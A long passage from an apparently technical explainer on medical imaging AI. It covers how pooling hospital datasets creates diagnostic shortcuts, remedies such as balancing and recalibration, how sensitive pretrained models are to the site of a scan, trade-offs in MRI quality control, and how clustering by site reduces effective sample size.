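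Compton and colleagues tested how often pooling does harm. They added CheXpert, from Stanford, and PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, Spain, to MIMIC and NIH. Each of the four collections has 100,000 to 243,000 X-rays. The nine diagnostic labels were seven findings, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, plus "any of these" and "no finding".

For each label, the researchers trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one. They tested both networks on held-out X-rays from both collections. Four collections make 12 ordered pairs, so nine labels give 108 comparisons. The researchers repeated each training run three times. They divided the test patients into four groups, sick and healthy at each hospital, and compared the networks by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where a network did worst.

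This design should favour pooling, since the added X-rays come from a hospital that is in the test. Yet worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). When the researchers shrank the pooled training set to the size of the single collection, it fell in 51% of comparisons, so some of the benefit of pooling came from having more X-rays.

If pooling made no difference, chance alone would lower worst-group accuracy about half the time, so these percentages are less alarming than they sound. The 43% figure shows that pooling often failed to help even under favourable conditions, but evidence of harm has to come from the pattern of errors.

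A program that guessed the diagnosis from the hospital would be right about sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other, and wrong about everyone else. In 37 of the 47 cases where pooling did harm, it raised accuracy for the patients such a program would get right and lowered it for the rest. A network that learned better signs of disease should not become less accurate for either group. In 44 of those 47 cases, and in 92 of all 108, the worst-classified group was one the program would get wrong.

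Adding a hospital with relatively few sick patients tended to do more harm. Compton and colleagues predicted the change in worst-group accuracy from the disease and the ratio of its prevalence at the two hospitals, and their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.57. But their formula has about 17 adjustable terms for 108 comparisons, so it would reach a correlation of about 0.4 on pure noise. Prevalence probably matters, but it does not predict the result for a particular pair of hospitals very well.

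The effect of pooling also depends on the disease. Adding data from a second hospital nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart but rarely improved detection of pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varied between hospitals. An enlarged heart is easier for a network to detect, so the network may gain less from recognising the hospital.

That mark is present in almost every part of the image. Using only a patch of 8 × 8 pixels at the centre, about a thousandth of the picture, a network distinguished X-rays in MIMIC and CheXpert from those in NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. With the same patch, it identified which of the four collections an X-ray came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The mark was also present in the internal features of the networks trained to detect disease, even for hospitals they had not trained on. This proves that the information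 was available to them, but not that they used it for diagnosis. The evidence for such use is the error pattern and the prevalence experiment by Zech and colleagues.

Each "hospital" in this experiment is a dataset, and the features that distinguish it come from its scanners, its patients and the way the institution prepared its files for release. MIMIC, for example, includes many intensive-care patients, whose breathing tubes and chest drains are visible signs of severe illness (*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Hospitals that exchange scans directly, in the same file format, might be harder to tell apart.

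### Balancing the hospitals

The obvious remedy is to make the disease equally common at every hospital in the training data. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy X-rays from the hospital with the lower prevalence. In the pneumonia example, about 1,480 of NIH's roughly 113,000 X-rays are labelled as pneumonia. To raise that share to MIMIC's 6.82%, a developer would have to keep about 20,000 healthy X-rays and discard the other 91,000.

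Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases that pooling had harmed, but in only 33 did the pooled model then beat the model trained on a single hospital. In the other 14 of the 47, it would still have been better not to add the second hospital. Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases that pooling had helped. Across all 108 comparisons, pooled training did worse than training on a single hospital 47 times without balancing and about 21 times with it.

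Balancing does harm partly because it discards data. When the researchers compared balanced and unbalanced training sets of equal size, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in only 16% of cases, compared with 27% when the sizes were not matched. Balancing helped most when the two hospitals' prevalences differed most, and this relationship was stronger than the one for pooling (a correlation of 0.74). A hospital whose partners have about the same share of sick patients has little reason to discard scans.

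The healthy scans that balancing removes can also be useful. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) used microscope images of lymph nodes, including 100 tumour images. A hospital mark appeared on 90% of the tumour images but only 10% of the healthy ones. With equal numbers of tumour and healthy images, the classifier relied partly on the mark and did worst. Adding healthy images raised its average accuracy across the groups, until healthy images heavily outnumbered tumour images and accuracy dropped again.

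Even perfect balance can leave a link between hospital and disease. Suppose either pneumonia or one hospital's scanner can make the lower lungs look hazy. A network that is unsure where an X-ray came from still gains from working out the hospital, because haze is weaker evidence of pneumonia at the hospital with that scanner. Balancing would be enough if every image fully revealed its hospital. Compton and colleagues found some support for this, though only from one of nine diseases. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), and the features of networks trained to detect it identified the hospital least well, with 93% accuracy compared with 99%.

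### Whether a different cut-off would remove the harm

The median worst-group accuracy in these experiments was only 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart, while tossing a coin would score about 0.50 in every group. These scores make the networks look worse at reading X-rays than they were, mostly because a fixed cut-off produces low scores when a disease is rare. If a score has to exceed 50% to count as positive, the evidence in an NIH patient's image must be about 75 times more common with pneumonia than without it, and about 14 times for a MIMIC patient, but few X-rays of pneumonia are that clear.

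The cut-off may also explain much of the apparent harm from pooling. A network trained only on MIMIC gives the NIH patient with the hazy patch a score of 59%, based on MIMIC's odds, so the patient counts as a correctly detected case. Adding NIH data to the training set lowers the score to 21%, and the same patient becomes a missed case. Worst-group accuracy falls, although 21% is the more accurate probability. Adding a low-prevalence hospital should therefore look harmful, which is the tendency Compton and colleagues found.

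The AUC within each hospital would separate the two explanations, because it does not depend on the cut-off. Compton and colleagues plot AUCs in an appendix but do not count how often they fell. In Zech and colleagues' study, pooling changed the AUC only slightly, from 0.802 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and from 0.750 to 0.733 at NIH. A lower cut-off shared by both hospitals would catch more cases, but identical lungs would still be treated differently depending on the hospital. Using a separate cut-off for each hospital or converting every score to a common prevalence would remove that difference. For the NIH patient, multiplying the odds by 5.5 turns 21% back into 59%.

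Kina and Petersen tried a correction of this kind on another shortcut, the chest drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. They trained a network on CheXpert images in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. They tested it on the hardest comparison, between patients with a collapsed lung but no drain and patients with a drain but no collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. Recalibrating the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if the condition were equally common in both groups, raised the AUC to 0.73. The network had learned the real signs of the disease, but its reliance on drains had masked them.

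The correction lowered the AUC from nearly 1 to 0.73 on the easy combination, where the drain pointed to the right answer. The test set had only 100 images. The correction also requires knowing which group each new patient belongs to, which is awkward for drains but easy for hospitals, since a hospital always knows where it took a scan. A hospital that contributed no training data would first need labelled scans of its own, or at least an estimate of how common the disease is among its patients.

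Compton and colleagues did not test reweighting, which balances the hospitals without discarding data. If each NIH pneumonia case counted 5.5 times in the loss, NIH's weighted odds would match MIMIC's, but any chance pattern in those 1,480 X-rays would also count 5.5 times. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work in which reweighting did about as well as discarding data, but not reliably better. *SpurCon* (2026) found that weighting groups by the inverse of their size gave the second-best results on CheXpert, behind its own method, but it defined the groups by a visible artefact, not by hospital. Reweighting would therefore probably reduce the harm in the 108 comparisons, but there is no good reason to expect it to remove all of the harm.

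Neither reweighting nor a new cut-off for each training hospital guarantees good results at other hospitals. At an unseen hospital, some images get higher scores because they resemble those of a high-prevalence training hospital, which makes the ranking of patients less accurate. The falling AUCs in Indiana fit this explanation, and a new cut-off would not raise them. The shortcut is therefore a serious problem for a company that sells its classifier to new hospitals. It matters much less to the stroke hospital, which will use the classifier only on its own patients, unless its departments differ as Mount Sinai's did.

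### Whether pretrained networks avoid the shortcut

Compton and colleagues used only one type of network, DenseNet-121, an old design that Zech and colleagues had also used. Later experiments have found the same weakness in other networks, but they test only parts of the mechanism and do not repeat the 108 comparisons.

*SpurBreast* (2025) trained two quite different networks on breast MRI. When the scanner's magnetic field strength was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, validation accuracy reached almost 100% within a few passes through the data, but test accuracy stayed at about 50%. When the diagnosis was instead linked to ethnicity, menopause or type of surgery, test accuracy stayed above 70%. Networks seem to exploit differences between machines more easily than differences between patients, perhaps because machine differences affect the whole image.

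The features of large pretrained models also contain information about where an image came from. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, examined 18 public models with X-rays from 79 sites. A simple classifier using the models' features identified which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner with 86% accuracy, and which of 37 institutions the image came from with 47%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 32% and 20%. Recognising the institution is harder among 37 than among four, so the near-perfect figures from earlier experiments may overstate how distinctive most hospitals are.

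The most thorough tests come from pathology, where models read microscope images of tissue and each laboratory cuts, stains and scans its samples differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, for all but one of them, a classifier could predict the medical centre from the model's features with 93% to 99% accuracy. Diagnostic errors tended to come from confusing a sample with others from the same centre.

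*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all the models. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, reports that one classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy samples. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), which is a point in favour of pooling at the pretraining stage.

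Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, come closest to repeating the experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied prevalence. They trained classifiers on top of six fixed, pretrained pathology models, using slides from two centres in each of four datasets. They kept the number of training slides constant while increasing the link between centre and diagnosis from none to complete (Cramér's V from 0 to 1). On test slides with no such link, balanced accuracy fell across models and datasets as the link in the training slides grew.

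The pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and NIH have a V of about 0.49, and those from MIMIC and NIH about 0.12, so only the lower half of the tested range resembles ordinary pooling. The models also varied greatly, and two that had learned from images paired with text held up well on a breast cancer dataset even when the link was strong.

Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a common harmonisation method that removes each centre's typical offset and spread from the features. It improved results in only 14 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset, and on average it lowered results by 0.63 percentage points. When one centre has most of the cancers, part of its apparent offset comes from the cancers, so removing the offset can also remove disease signal.

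Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, had proposed a way round this. Their method splits each internal feature into a part explained by site, a part explained by diagnosis and a remainder, then subtracts only the site's part. It reduced the networks' dependence on site and similar variables with little or no loss of accuracy. But the split becomes unreliable as site and diagnosis approach complete overlap, because their effects can then no longer be separated.

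Kina and Petersen also recalibrated classifiers built on two frozen pretrained models, including MedImageInsight, the network used in the Mayo Clinic experiment. For MedImageInsight, recalibration raised the AUC on the hard combination from 0.64 to 0.89 but lowered it on the easy combination from 0.90 to 0.73. The recalibrated classifier did better on cases that contradicted the shortcut than on cases that fitted it, so the adjustment seems to have gone too far.

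Retraining the large model may work better. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) adjusted ten pathology models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. Their average score on Kömen and colleagues' robustness index, which measures how far similar features reflect similar tissue rather than the same centre, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Performance on other benchmarks also improved, so a network does not have to lose accuracy to become less sensitive to the hospital. However, the index does not measure how diagnostic classifiers perform when trained on hospitals with very different prevalences, so balancing and hospital-specific cut-offs are still worthwhile with these models.

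## Whether quality control is worth the scans it removes

Quality control deals with individual scans, whereas balancing and recalibration deal with differences between whole hospitals. A person or a program checks each scan or label and removes, repairs or down-weights the bad ones. The stroke hospital could do this to all 12,000 scans before training, but it would lose some of them, mostly from patients who had trouble lying still. Training on the remaining scans would have to improve the classifier enough to justify that loss.

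### How people and programs judge a scan

Traditionally, a trained person inspects every scan. Esteban, Birman and colleagues (2017), in *MRIQC*, showed two experts a 20-second animation of each brain scan and asked them to label it "accept", "doubtful" or "exclude". On the 100 scans that both experts rated, their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.39, and merging "accept" with "doubtful" raised it only to 0.51. The set of excluded scans would therefore differ noticeably from one reader to another.

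Programs can measure quality more consistently. Esteban and colleagues' MRIQC software calculates 64 numbers for each scan. One is the difference in brightness between grey and white matter, relative to the noise. Another is the amount of signal in the air around the head, which should be almost zero but rises when movement smears signal from the head into the background. Other programs reconstruct the brain's surface and count the holes in the reconstruction, since blurred scans produce more defects.

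These numbers depend on the scanner as well as the patient, so a cut-off that works at one hospital may fail at another. Esteban and colleagues tried to solve this by training a quality classifier on the 64 numbers, using expert ratings of 1,102 scans from 17 sites in the ABIDE autism collection. In leave-one-site-out testing, it agreed with the experts on 76% of scans, plus or minus 13 points across sites. It also reached 76% on 265 scans from two further sites, but accepting every scan would have scored 72%, because the expert had excluded only 28% of them. The raw numbers also clustered by site, so a quality classifier has the same trouble with unfamiliar hospitals as a diagnostic classifier does.

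### Biased measurements in the ABCD study

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study scanned nearly 12,000 children aged 9 and 10 at 22 US sites. For *Uncovering and mitigating bias in large, automated MRI analyses of brain development* (Elyounssi, Kunitoki and colleagues, 2023), one research coordinator inspected 10,295 of the scans by eye and rated how much manual correction each would need. *Nature Neuroscience* published the work in 2025 as *Addressing artifactual bias in large, automated MRI analyses of brain development*. The last column of the table gives the share of scans in each rating group that ABCD's own quality check had advised against using.

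| Rating | Scans | Share of all scans | Flagged by ABCD's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minimal correction | 4,630 | 45.0% | 0.4% |
| 2, moderate correction | 4,063 | 39.5% | 1.4% |
| 3, substantial correction | 1,383 | 13.4% | 10.6% |
| 4, unusable | 219 | 2.1% | 48.9% |

More than half the scans were below the top rating, and the standard check passed about half of the unusable ones.

The software also generally found a thinner cortex (the brain's outer layer) and a larger surface area in the poorer scans, and the gap widened as the ratings got worse. Compared with the best scans, cortical thickness differed significantly in 39 of 68 brain regions for scans rated 2, in 55 for scans rated 3 and in 61 for scans rated 4. A larger sample can't fix this, because errors in one direction don't average out the way random noise does.

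The children with poor scans also tended to be slightly younger than the rest, were more often boys, and had more behavioural problems such as aggression and rule-breaking. Elyounssi and colleagues found 3 brain regions whose volume was related to these problems when they used only the best scans, 21 when they added scans rated 2, and 43 when they used all the scans.

Some of the new regions may be real findings, because a larger sample can detect weaker effects. Effect size helps to distinguish these from errors caused by poor scans. If an effect is real, adding more children should make the estimate more certain but leave its size about the same. According to The Transmitter's *Poor image quality introduces systematic bias into large neuroimaging datasets*, the size stayed steady in nine additional regions, which suggests that these were real. In some others it more than doubled as soon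 as the researchers added scans rated 2, probably because children with behavioural problems move more in the scanner, and movement changes the measured volume.

Poor scans can also hide real effects. The cortex gets thinner during adolescence, and this effect looked weaker as Elyounssi and colleagues added poorer scans. Younger children should have a thicker cortex, but they also tended to have worse scans, which make the cortex look thinner and would partly hide the age difference.

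This study didn't train a classifier, but one trained to pick out children with behavioural problems could use the effects of movement as a shortcut, which would make it look more accurate when the poor scans are included. When sick patients move more than healthy ones, a drop in accuracy after quality control may therefore mean that the classifier has lost a shortcut rather than useful data.

### Why classifiers may need less quality control than group statistics

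Hoffstaedter, Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of MRI Image Quality on Statistical and Predictive Analysis*, compared the two kinds of analysis directly, using brain scans of healthy adults from three public datasets. A program graded each scan from 1 (excellent) to 6, and they drew groups with the best scans, the worst scans or a random selection, always with the same balance of age and sex. For each group they tested 3,747 local measurements of grey matter for a difference between men and women, and the table gives the number of significant differences.

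| Scans used | 760 people | 1,094 people |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 14 | 299 |
| Random | 108 | 450 |
| Best | 219 | 731 |

With 760 people, choosing the best scans instead of the worst gave about 16 times as many significant differences. But for a classifier trained to tell men from women, scan quality barely mattered in two of the three datasets. Its AUC was 0.77 in one and 0.74 in the other, whichever scans were used. In the third dataset, it rose from 0.64 with the worst scans to 0.71 with the best.

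The two analyses differ partly because Hoffstaedter and colleagues ran thousands of tests and so used a very strict threshold, and a small change in noise can push many measurements across it. For example, if men and women differ on a measurement by 0.35 standard deviations, with 380 people in each group, the test statistic is about 4.8, above the threshold of about 4.4. If poorer scans raise the standard deviation by a fifth, the difference shrinks to 0.29 standard deviations and the statistic to 4.0, so the measurement is no longer significant. The accuracy of a classifier using that measurement alone would fall only from 57% to 56%.

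These datasets also contained few very bad scans. The average grade was between 2 and 2.5, which counts as good or satisfactory, and the best and worst groups included some of the same people. The study is decent evidence that developers don't need to discard slightly imperfect scans, but it doesn't show what they should do with unusable ones.

### Removing people who moved in the ABIDE autism study

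Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013) also tested the effect of head movement in *Multisite functional connectivity MRI classification of autism*, the study that reached 60% accuracy with 964 people from 16 sites. They used functional MRI, which records a long series of images of the whole brain, and deleted the images taken around any head movement of more than 0.2 mm. After this, 86.2% of participants still had more than half of their images. When the researchers counted only those participants, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points across five versions of the classifier, but none of these gains was statistically significant (p > 0.18).

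This result is weaker evidence against quality control than it looks. The statistical test treated the full sample and the reduced sample as two separate groups of people, although one contains the other. With that test, only a gain of about 4.5 points or more would count as significant. Nielsen and colleagues seem to have scored the same predictions on fewer people. If so, a 3.1-point gain from removing 133 people would mean the classifier was about 22 points less accurate on them than on everyone else. For the smallest gain, 0.6 points, the gap would have been about 4 points.

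Even the larger gap would show only that the classifier does worse on people who move, and that leaving them out of the test hides this. It would not show that training without bad scans produces a better classifier.

Most of the excluded people were autistic. Nielsen and colleagues report exclusions of 8.8% for the autism group and 5.0% for the controls. These appear to be shares of the whole sample, since they add up to the 13.8% of participants who fell below the cut-off. If so, the cut-off removed about 19% of the autistic participants and 9% of the controls.

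Movement alone would therefore predict diagnosis in this sample nearly as well as the classifier did. Labelling everyone below the cut-off as autistic and everyone else as a control would be correct about 57.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the classifier. The classifier probably wasn't relying on movement in this way, because its accuracy would then have fallen when the people who moved most were left out, and it rose. But the autistic participants who passed the cut-off had still lost more images to movement than the controls who passed, so the cut-off reduced the link between movement and diagnosis without removing it.

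### Good and poor scans in prostate cancer

The ABIDE comparison changed the test set. To learn whether poor scans help or harm training, researchers have to vary the training set and test each resulting model on the same scans. Tang, Rajwa and colleagues (2025) did this with prostate MRI in *Impact of Clinical Image Quality on Efficient Foundation Model Finetuning*. They fine-tuned ProFound, a network pretrained on large collections of prostate scans, on 483 cases from 21 centres. Expert radiologists had graded 452 of the cases as good quality and 31 as poor.

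One study compared three training sets: 180 cases with good scans, 16 with poor scans, or all 196. The researchers enlarged each set to 1,080 examples by adding slightly rotated and shifted copies, then tested every model on sets of 60 cases in which the ratio of good to poor scans ranged from 14:1 to 2:1.

| What the model predicted | Training scans that worked best |
|---|---|
| Radiologist's suspicion score, from 1 to 5 | Good and poor together |
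| Suspicion score of 3 or more | Good only, in most test sets |
| Suspicion score of 4 or more | Good and poor together, but significantly better than good only when a third of the test scans were poor |
| More aggressive cancer (Gleason score of 3+4 or higher) | Good and poor together, which gave the steadiest results |

The two middle rows use the same radiologists' scores with different cutoffs, and a different training set does better in each. This may be because the tasks differ, but with so few cases it may also be chance. Either way, a developer can't assume that a rule about poor scans will carry over from one diagnosis to another.

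Tang and colleagues also trained the same network without pretraining. Averaged over tasks and test sets, pretraining raised accuracy by 12.55 points when the labelled scans were all good and by 8.34 points when they were mixed, but lowered it by 0.31 points when they were all poor. This looks like strong evidence that poor scans cancel the benefit of pretraining.

The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because the poor training set had only 16 patients. To reach 1,080 examples, each of them had to appear about 67 times, while each patient in the good set appeared six times. Rotating a scan by a few degrees doesn't add a new patient, so the network probably memorised the 16 it had. Without an experiment that trains on 16 good cases, nobody can tell how much of the drop from 12.55 to −0.31 comes from poor quality and how much from having so few patients. Pretraining usually helps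 most when labelled cases are scarce, which is a reason to suspect that quality played a part.

The test sets have a similar problem. Only 15 poor cases were left after training, but a test set of 60 with a 2:1 ratio needs 20, and Tang and colleagues don't explain where the other five came from. The results for the poorest test sets, which matter most for the question, are the least reliable.

The mixed model is the most relevant to a hospital, since few would train on poor scans alone. It was trained on all 180 good cases plus 16 poor ones, and it did better than the good-only model on some tasks and worse on others. But the copying made poor scans half of its training examples, although they are only 6% of the cases from these centres. Pooling everything without copying would give poor scans much less influence, so the experiment probably exaggerates both the harm and the benefit of keeping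 them.

### Quality control for pretraining archives

Checking a million scans by eye is impractical, so developers have to rely on programs. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* describes how the developers of Neuro-JEPA aligned each scan to a standard brain template and measured how closely the two matched. They set the cut-offs by looking through the worst matches, aiming to discard scans with missing tissue or extreme noise and keep mildly flawed ones. The filtering reduced the archive from 1,639,685 scans to 1,551,862, a loss of about 5%.

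Researchers tested the filter by pretraining one network on 30% of the cleaned archive and another on the same scans plus 25,000 that the filter had rejected. The rejected scans made up about 5% of the second network's pretraining data, and that network did worse on the later diagnostic tasks.

The rejected scans made up 5% of the data, but they could still matter because many showed only part of a brain or almost none of it. Neuro-JEPA learns by predicting hidden regions from visible ones, so these scans gave it little or nothing to predict from. The developers found that such scans could also make training unstable.

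The sample size lost by removing these scans matters very little. Training on the full archive instead of a tenth of it improved Neuro-JEPA's average AUC by about 1.3%. If each tenfold increase in data improves AUC by that much, losing 5% of the scans lowers it by about 0.03%. For an archive this large, removal is worthwhile even if the bad scans do only slight harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to a hospital with 31 bleeds, where each discarded bleed is 3% of the total.

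Strict cut-offs for how closely a scan must match a standard template could remove some of the most seriously ill patients, because a brain with a large tumour or a major bleed matches the template less well than a healthy one does. Developers can check for this by comparing the diagnoses of rejected and accepted patients.

Labels may need less checking than images at the pretraining stage. Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *Good Enough?*, studied networks that outline organs in abdominal scans. They replaced the original outlines in four datasets of 100 to 5,200 cases with outlines drawn by seven different models. The new outlines ranged from very rough to nearly as good as the originals, with Dice scores between 39 and 95, where 0 means no overlap with the original outline and 100 means a perfect match.

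Networks trained on these outlines and used directly performed better when the labels were better. Label errors did less harm with the largest dataset than with the small ones, so the additional data compensated for some of them. But after the same networks were fine-tuned on a separate dataset with good labels, those pretrained on the roughest outlines did about as well as the others, and most pretrained networks beat a network with no pretraining.

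For the stroke hospital, this suggests using the outside scans for pretraining and spending its radiologists' time on its own 2,000 labels. But the evidence only partly applies to diagnosis, because a rough organ outline can still be in the right place. The model that drew the worst outlines even received a box around the correct organ. A wrong diagnosis isn't partly correct, and a hospital that counts old strokes makes the same mistake on every such patient.

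### Which patients quality control removes

Quality control removes some groups more than others. Poor scans came disproportionately from older and more disabled people in Krag and colleagues' stroke study, from younger children and those with more symptoms in ABCD, and from autistic people in ABIDE. *Systematic comparisons of different quality control approaches*, which covers three large collections of children's scans, raises the same concern about younger and more impaired participants.

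Excluding scans can also change the mix of hospitals. In ABCD, scans from Philips machines had an average rating of 1.34, compared with 1.71 for Siemens and 1.96 for General Electric, where lower is better. The difference remained after Elyounssi and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and symptoms. A single cut-off would therefore remove more scans from hospitals with General Electric machines. If those hospitals also had more sick patients, the cut-off would shift the balance of disease between sites, which can strengthen or weaken the hospital shortcut.

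Developers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the remaining participants from groups that lost a larger share of their scans. In ABIDE, about 81% of autistic participants and 91% of controls passed the cut-off. Counting each remaining autistic person 1/0.81 = 1.23 times and each remaining control 1/0.91 = 1.10 times would restore the original balance. This works well only if the people who passed resemble those in the same group who didn't. An autistic person who can lie still for the whole scan may differ from one who can't, and weighting can't recover information about the people excluded.

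### Why a clean test set gives a misleading score

Removing poor scans from the training set can make a classifier better or worse, but removing them from the test set almost always raises its measured performance without changing the classifier.

Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 90% of strokes on sharp scans and 60% on blurred ones, and that 15% of stroke patients have blurred scans. On a test set with the blurred scans removed, its sensitivity is 90%. In the emergency department, it is 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 60% = 85.5%, so the classifier misses 145 of every 1,000 stroke patients instead of the 100 expected from the test. Removing blurred scans from the test set overstates sensitivity whenever a classifier does worse on them.

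Quality control can also change a classifier's accuracy by changing how common the disease is in the sample. If the cut-off in ABIDE removed 19% of autistic people and 9% of controls, the share of controls rose from 53.6% to 56.4%. A program that labelled everyone a control would have gained 2.8 points of accuracy from the exclusions alone. Nielsen and colleagues' classifier was about equally accurate for both groups, so this effect can't explain much of its gain, but it would matter for a classifier that is much better at recognising healthy people than patients.

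Su and colleagues found higher accuracy after cleaning their depression data, but this result has the same weakness, since the messy scans were also missing from the test set. A developer should leave out of the test set only scans that doctors would refuse to use, such as those they would repeat, and should report how many patients this affected alongside the classifier's results.

### Removing, repairing, weighting or keeping poor scans

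Removing poor scans is the simplest option, and it often shrinks the sample only slightly. Suppose that 15% of scans are poor, about the share that received the two worst ratings in ABCD, and that they are right on average but noisier than the others. If the goal is to estimate a single average, as in the bleed example, the table shows how much larger the expected squared error is than if every scan were good.

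| Noise variance of poor scans, compared with good ones | Keep them all | Remove the poor ones | Give poor ones less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +15% | +18% | +8% |
| 4 times | +45% | +18% | +13% |
| 10 times | +135% | +18% | +16% |

Keeping all the scans is better than removing the poor ones only if the poor scans have less than about 2.2 times the variance of the good ones. Weighting each scan by the inverse of its variance is always best, but for very noisy scans it is hardly better than removing them. These figures are only a guide for neural networks. Weighting also needs a quality score for each scan, and Esteban and colleagues' results suggest that these scores are unreliable at new hospitals.

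The table assumes that errors in poor scans are random, but in ABCD they weren't. If the errors run in one direction, giving poor scans less weight reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Removing the scans eliminates that bias, but it also removes a larger share of some groups than others, which can introduce a new bias. That risk is a better reason to hesitate over removal than the smaller sample.

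Repairing a flawed scan, rather than removing it, keeps the patient in the data. For functional MRI, a simple repair is to delete only the images spoiled by movement, as Nielsen and colleagues did. For structural scans, a developer can adjust the measurements statistically. When Elyounssi and colleagues adjusted for the number of holes in the reconstructed surface, the differences in cortical thickness between the best scans and the poorer ones shrank by 42% to 59%. Around half of the bias remained, as did some false links with behaviour.

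They also corrected the reconstructed surfaces of 180 scans by hand, all with one of the two best ratings. The measured cortical thickness changed significantly in 40 of the 68 regions. In 18 of those 40, editing had a similar effect on scans of 292 other young people from a Boston hospital. So even scans that pass quality control contain errors that affect the measurements. The expected thinning of the cortex with age also became slightly clearer after editing, which suggests the edits made the measurements more accurate.

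Manual correction is too slow for most developers. Mass General's *Artifactual Bias in Large MRI Analyses of Brain Development Is Pervasive* reports that correcting a top-rated scan takes about 30 minutes, and Elyounssi and colleagues report that a difficult one can take several days. At 30 minutes each, the stroke hospital's 12,000 scans would take one person about three years of full-time work. The edits correct the surface that software draws around the brain, so they would not help a network that works directly on the images.

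The stroke hospital should probably start by removing scans that show little or no usable brain, since the network can't learn anything about stroke from them. It has more reason to keep the moderately blurred ones, because its doctors will have to diagnose patients from similar scans. Scans that show bleeds are few enough that a radiologist should look at each one before anyone discards it. For the remaining scans, the hospital can train classifiers with several quality cut-offs and compare them on scans from its own recent patients, including the blurred ones.

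## How many patients each site needs to contribute

After quality control, some hospitals may have only a few dozen usable scans to contribute. A developer who wants 2,000 patients could collect 200 from each of 10 sites or 20 from each of 100. Using 100 sites gives a much better idea of how a classifier will perform at hospitals in general, but 20 patients are too few to learn much about any one hospital.

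### Why 2,000 patients may count as 183

Patients at the same site tend to resemble one another, because they share scanners, doctors and a neighbourhood. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that lies between sites:

ρ = s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²)

Here s_b² is the variance between sites and s_w² is the variance between patients within a site. If ρ is 0, patients at the same site are no more alike than patients at different sites. If ρ is 1, all patients at a site are identical, so measuring more than one adds no information.

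Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on n patients, m from each site, to estimate its average accuracy across hospitals. The expected squared error of that average is s_b² divided by the number of sites, plus s_w² divided by n. This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the error that n patients from n different hospitals would give, so the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this formula to the two ways of collecting 2,000 patients.

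| ρ | 10 sites of 200 patients | 100 sites of 20 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 669 | 1,681 |
| 0.05 | 183 | 1,026 |
| 0.10 | 96 | 690 |

At a within-site correlation of ρ = 0.05, ten sites provide no more information than 10/0.05 = 200 independent patients, however many patients each site contributes. For a classifier that is 70% accurate, ignoring the sites gives a 95% margin of about 2 percentage points for both the 100-site and 10-site datasets. The correct margin is about 2.8 points with 100 sites and 6.6 points with 10.

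The table's lowest and highest values of ρ are those *Design effect in multicenter studies* used to simulate trials with 5 to 100 centres, and 0.05 lies between them. *Clustering in surgical trials* calculated ρ for 198 outcomes in ten multicentre trials and concluded that clustering was a bigger problem than researchers had acknowledged, although the individual estimates were very uncertain. Those trials measured patients' outcomes, not a classifier's accuracy. For a classifier that is 70% accurate on average, ρ = 0.05 would mean that its true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

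If the stroke hospital's 12,000 scans came equally from six sites and ρ were 0.05, they would give about as much information as 119 independent patients for predicting performance at new hospitals. In a test on the hospital's own patients, each of its own scans counts in full.

The formula also doesn't apply to comparisons within sites. If every site contributes equal numbers of patients and controls, any feature of the site affects both groups and cancels out in the comparison. For estimating the average difference between the groups, 2,000 people would then be equivalent to 2,000/(1 − ρ), or about 2,105, independent people. If five of the ten sites contributed only patients and the other five only controls, the same 2,000 people would be equivalent to 183. A small site that contributes both groups can therefore be more useful than a large site that contributes only one.

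Recruiting a site also costs money, for contracts, ethics approval and data transfer. If that fixed cost equals the cost of C patients, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to take

m = √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ)

patients from each site. With ρ = 0.05, this is about 19 patients if a site costs as much as 20 patients, and about 44 if it costs as much as 100. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another site.

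### What 20 or 30 patients can't show

These calculations favour many small sites, but a small site has too few patients to give a reliable estimate of the classifier's accuracy there. Testing a 70% accurate classifier on 30 patients from one hospital gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so the measured accuracy could easily be 55% or 85%. With 20 patients the margin is 20 points. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 320 patients.

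Cross-validation doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few patients. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, put the margin of error at about 10 percentage points for 100 people and found that researchers often report much smaller margins because they calculate the standard error from the differences between folds. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share most of their patients, so the ten results aren't independent and vary too little to reflect the full uncertainty.

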